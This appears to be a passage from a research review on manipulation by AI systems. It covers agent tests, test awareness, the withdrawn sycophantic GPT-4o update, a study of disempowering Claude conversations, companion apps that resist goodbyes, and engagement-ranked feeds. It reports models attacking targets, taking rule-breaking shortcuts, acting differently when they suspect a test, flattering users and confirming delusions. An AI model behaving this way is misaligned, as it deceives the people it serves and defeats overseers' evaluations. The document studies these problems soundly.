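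The rate rose with capability among the three OpenAI models, and also from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. The reasons models gave for holding back suggest why. An agent that holds back only because it can't get an account or find a way in will go further once it becomes more skilled, but greater skill gives an agent no reason to change if it holds back because the target is outside its task. On this view, capability lets agents act on an existing willingness to manipulate but need not create it. GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it attacked in about a third of its runs but, when it didn't, mainly said that the target was outside its task.

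When developers train models differently, capability is a poor guide to which model will manipulate more. Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked, although it is a later version of the model that attacked most. In the office tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut about as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (16.7 and 17.3 per cent), whereas GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 never did. Pro responded better to correction, however. When the honest route was blocked, a reminder of the rules reduced Pro's shortcuts from 7 of 9 runs to none. Flash still took the shortcut in 4 of 9 runs after the reminder. In *CogManip*, newer and stronger Gemini models scored higher than older ones, but GPT-5.4 was in the same lower group as GPT-3.5.

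### How awareness of a test changes the answer

Some of the improvement in later Claude models may not be real, because they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the scenarios were testing their alignment (whether they would act as intended and stay within limits). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse when it doesn't. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of training from that of test awareness.

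Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. If an agent thinks that the people in a scenario don't exist, it might deceive them without being willing to deceive anyone real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were made up. Its 32 per cent may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, although the attacks still broke the limits of its task. Because awareness can bias results in either direction, neither the rise among OpenAI's models nor the fall among Anthropic's can be taken at face value.

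More realistic tests can make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. In the office tasks, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected that testers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, but took the shortcut anyway. The count can't include suspicions that the models didn't write down.

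A model's belief that nobody real is involved is also a poor excuse for what it does in a test, because it may believe the same thing when real people are involved. OpenAI has reported signs of this belief in 0.76 per cent of its models' internal work outside tests. Mythos 5 often decided that a real maintainer was simulated, and its arguments for this became convenient but not very convincing. Developers who want to know how an agent will treat real people therefore have to test both how it decides who is real and how it behaves after deciding.

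## Deployed assistants and recommender systems

Products already in use show how AI systems treat real people, but the cause of their behaviour is often hard to identify because few companies describe what they optimised for. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a partial exception, since the company explained how it had changed the reward.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

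OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

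An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of a thumbs signal and a primary signal, and a flattering answer gains 0.3 points on the first but loses 0.2 on the second. Training favours flattery once the thumbs signal has more than 40 per cent of the weight. If two changes each move 25 per cent of the weight to the thumbs signal, either would look safe if tested alone, but together they would make training favour flattery.

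The update did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares the results with the old version's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was also a form of optimisation. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that engineers made many versions of the update and gave users the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that daily and weekly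 return rates had become the key measure of success. Choosing a model this way is like best-of-N applied to whole models instead of answers. It also rewards effects that last for days, much like the outer loops in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough if the company judges long-term satisfaction by whether people return, because HH did well on that measure too. OpenAI also announced more direct changes, saying it would test for sycophancy before releases and let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results were good.

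OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but the model became more sycophantic anyway, which is good evidence for the discovery reading. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs reward was responsible, because OpenAI introduced and withdrew several changes together and published no results for the thumbs reward alone. Some of the behaviour also may not have been manipulative.

### What people ask Claude to decide

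One faulty update doesn't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that might disempower the user. By this they meant conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

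A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical tool use. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three kinds of potential harm, on a four-step scale from none to severe. *Reality distortion potential* means the conversation could give the user false beliefs. *Value judgement distortion potential* means the user hands moral judgements over to the assistant, and *action distortion potential* means the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's, a fairly lenient test on a four-step scale.

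Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

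In some of the worst cases, people believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. The assistant treated ordinary events as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users built more elaborate theories on each reply. The most common way the assistant could distort users' view of reality was by agreeing with what they already believed, and it rarely invented false information.

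However, much of what the study counted was people asking whether they were in the wrong, what they should do, or exactly what to write to a partner, and they usually accepted the answer. In the conversations with value judgement distortion potential, nearly all users sought a verdict. An assistant that writes a break-up message on request hasn't bypassed anyone's reasoning, even if the sender later regrets it. So these two categories are poor measures of manipulation.

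Confirming a delusion is much closer to manipulation, because it strengthens a false impression. But the conversations don't show whether the assistant did this because training had rewarded agreement or because it was imitating agreeable people in its training text. The study could also have missed some manipulation. For example, if an assistant hid a failed tool call from a customer, the first filter might have discarded the conversation as technical.

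The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote, then told it "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the assistant, and people who still believe something false don't know there is anything to report.

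### Why users and a preference model disagreed

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations where a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Conversations where a user seemed to have acted against their own values, or made a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, were rated below average, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. As with the phantom flight, users can mark a conversation down for a harm only if they have noticed it.

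These ratings might suggest that training on approval would make disempowering answers more common. The researchers tested this with a *preference model*, a reward model that had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, and kept the 360 that most often drew such answers from a smaller model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers used best-of-N to select the ones that the preference model scored highest.

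Increasing N had little effect on how common disempowering answers were. By Shapira and colleagues' theorem for best-of-N, this means that such answers had almost no covariance with high scores, on average across the prompts. The preference model therefore gave little protection against them, though it may have favoured them on some prompts and penalised them on others.

The two tests gave different results partly because they used different judges. Users rated conversations about their own lives, while the preference model had learned a broader standard that includes honesty and avoiding harm. OpenAI described a similar contrast between its signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the primary reward, which had limited sycophancy.

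Best-of-N also compares answers to the same prompt, while the ratings compare different people in different conversations. Suppose people who ask for direction give a thumbs up 80 per cent of the time whatever the assistant says, and everyone else does so 60 per cent of the time. Disempowering answers would then have above-average ratings because they mostly go to people who ask for direction, and rewarding thumbs up wouldn't make them more common. Sharma and colleagues found higher ratings for disempowering answers in every subject area, so the topic alone doesn't explain the difference, but they had no ratings of other answers to the same messages.

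Experiments can supply that missing comparison. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Cheng and others in which people rated sycophantic models as better and trusted them more, although the models made people less willing to repair a quarrel. This suggests that the high approval is at least partly a response to what the assistant says.

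Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also show that a different training objective can make models side with users less often. They had a model simulate the other people affected by a user's plans, such as a partner or colleague, and judge which answers each would accept. Training then favoured answers acceptable to everyone. When users said they intended to cause harm, the share of clear verdicts that endorsed the plan fell from 34.4 to 3.4 per cent, on average across four models. In personal conflicts where online readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models still took the user's side 34.1 per cent of the time, down from 75 per cent.

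In Sharma and colleagues' rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The timing could suggest an effect of capability, but the rise was gradual, and the researchers can't attribute it to any model. People may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Better models may also make fewer obvious mistakes for people to complain about, so that personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

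### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some of the clearest manipulation in deployed products comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and classified the replies themselves.

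They judged 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies to be manipulative, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. The average for these five apps is 37.4 per cent. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which can be mild. In other replies, the companion claimed to need the user or described grabbing the user's arm.

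De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these tactics work on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
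|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has something more to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer, but the researchers found no sign that people stayed because they enjoyed it. They read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, or because they were curious about what the chatbot would say.

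The last column suggests how a longer horizon might change the incentive. An optimiser scored on the next few minutes would favour all five tactics over a neutral goodbye. If it were scored on whether people kept the app, it would probably drop the claims of need and the pretended restraint, but it could keep the hint that the companion has something more to say. That hint held people longest and didn't noticeably make them want to leave the app. However, people may react differently to an imagined app than they would after months with a companion they care about.

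### Did designers or optimisation produce the clinging?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative goodbyes came from optimising the model, from developers' prompts or from side effects of fine-tuning. The developers of all the commercial apps have a business motive for them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that developers who make money from engagement have an incentive to make users feel that a companion needs their care. But they can do this by writing a needy character, without training the model on engagement.

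In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest several other causes as hypotheses to test. Language models learn from fiction and online posts full of jealous lovers. Developers may want a companion to seem believable, and some users choose possessive characters, such as Character.ai's "possessive boyfriend". On three of the apps, De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random, so some of the clinging may have come from how those characters were written.

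One of the audited apps, Chai, did optimise for engagement, at least in the past. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai trained a reward model on its users' conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. The app then used best-of-N sampling to send the candidate reply with the highest predicted engagement. In tests on real users, the best version made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and increased the number of people who came back by more than 30 per cent.

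This objective directly rewards keeping a user who is trying to leave. A neutral goodbye usually ends the conversation, so it counts as a failure, while a hint that the chatbot has something more to say gets a reply. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five commercial apps, which is evidence against the idea that optimising for engagement explains most of the differences between apps.

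But it isn't strong evidence that such optimisation is harmless. Two years passed between Chai's paper and the audit, and the company may have changed its method. Choosing among a few drafts is also weak optimisation. If 2 per cent of drafts pressed a departing user to stay, picking the best of four could raise the share among replies sent to about 8 per cent at most. Flourish's clean record is just as hard to interpret, because the app differs from the others in its purpose, its design and how much its maker gains from long conversations.

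Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, define manipulative behaviour by its effect on users because, they argue, it is often unclear whether the behaviour is designed or emerges from training. They showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies. Participants readily noticed privacy intrusions and overconfident claims but often missed flattery and other tactics that resemble ordinary politeness. A few preferred the manipulative replies because they were comforting or entertaining. If real users react the same way, their ratings will do little to discourage these tactics, whether designed or learned.

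### Feeds and video recommendations

The effect of optimisation is easier to isolate on social media, because a platform can also show posts in chronological order. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had about 800 users of Twitter (now X) rate posts from their usual feed, which ranked posts by expected engagement, and from a chronological one. The engagement ranking showed them more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. These posts made users feel worse about the other side, and users didn't prefer the political posts that the ranking chose to those in the chronological feed.

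The audit supports the incentive reading because it shows that a real system's objective can favour posts that people say they don't want. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility, though it might also have shown people more posts from their own side. But the audit compared feeds at one point in time, so it didn't test whether the ranking was changing people's tastes to make them easier to engage, as simulated recommenders have learned to do.

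Studies of YouTube have found much less cause for concern. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues had automated accounts watch the same videos as real users. Some bots then kept copying the user's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest for bots that had copied heavy consumers of partisan videos. When bots with this heavily partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos.

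The two findings are compatible because the Twitter audit compared an engagement ranking with no ranking, while the YouTube study compared recommendations with what users chose for themselves. Twitter's ranking could favour hostile posts even if YouTube's recommendations are milder than many viewers' own choices. The YouTube result also comes from the system after the company changed it in 2019, so it provides little evidence about earlier versions.

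Studies that use bots to record what YouTube recommends can't measure how watching those videos changes people. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured that effect in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a copy of YouTube's interface and nearly 9,000 participants. Politically slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' views about policy. The exposures were short, however, and a system has more incentive to change someone's preferences when it has longer to benefit from the change.

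A longer experiment did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made some political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. Neither switch significantly changed how hostile people felt towards the other party.

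So a deployed ranking system can change what people think. X's system may have done this as a side effect of showing posts that get clicks now, rather than by selecting posts because changing people's opinions would produce more clicks later. To tell whether this was user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, researchers would have to train a second recommender for comparison.

Outsiders can't examine how a commercial system was trained, because the companies hold the training code and the records of what each person saw. But they can sometimes change what people see. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days, without the company's help. This changed people's feelings about the other party by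 about two points on a 100-point scale. The method can show how the posts affect readers, but not why the ranking system selects them.

Chatbots have no equivalent of the chronological feed to compare against. The closest substitute would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a reward for approval or engagement and one without, and give them to similar groups of users. OpenAI could do this for its April 2025 update by adding only the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to one copy, then measuring how often each copy misled users as well as which one they preferred.
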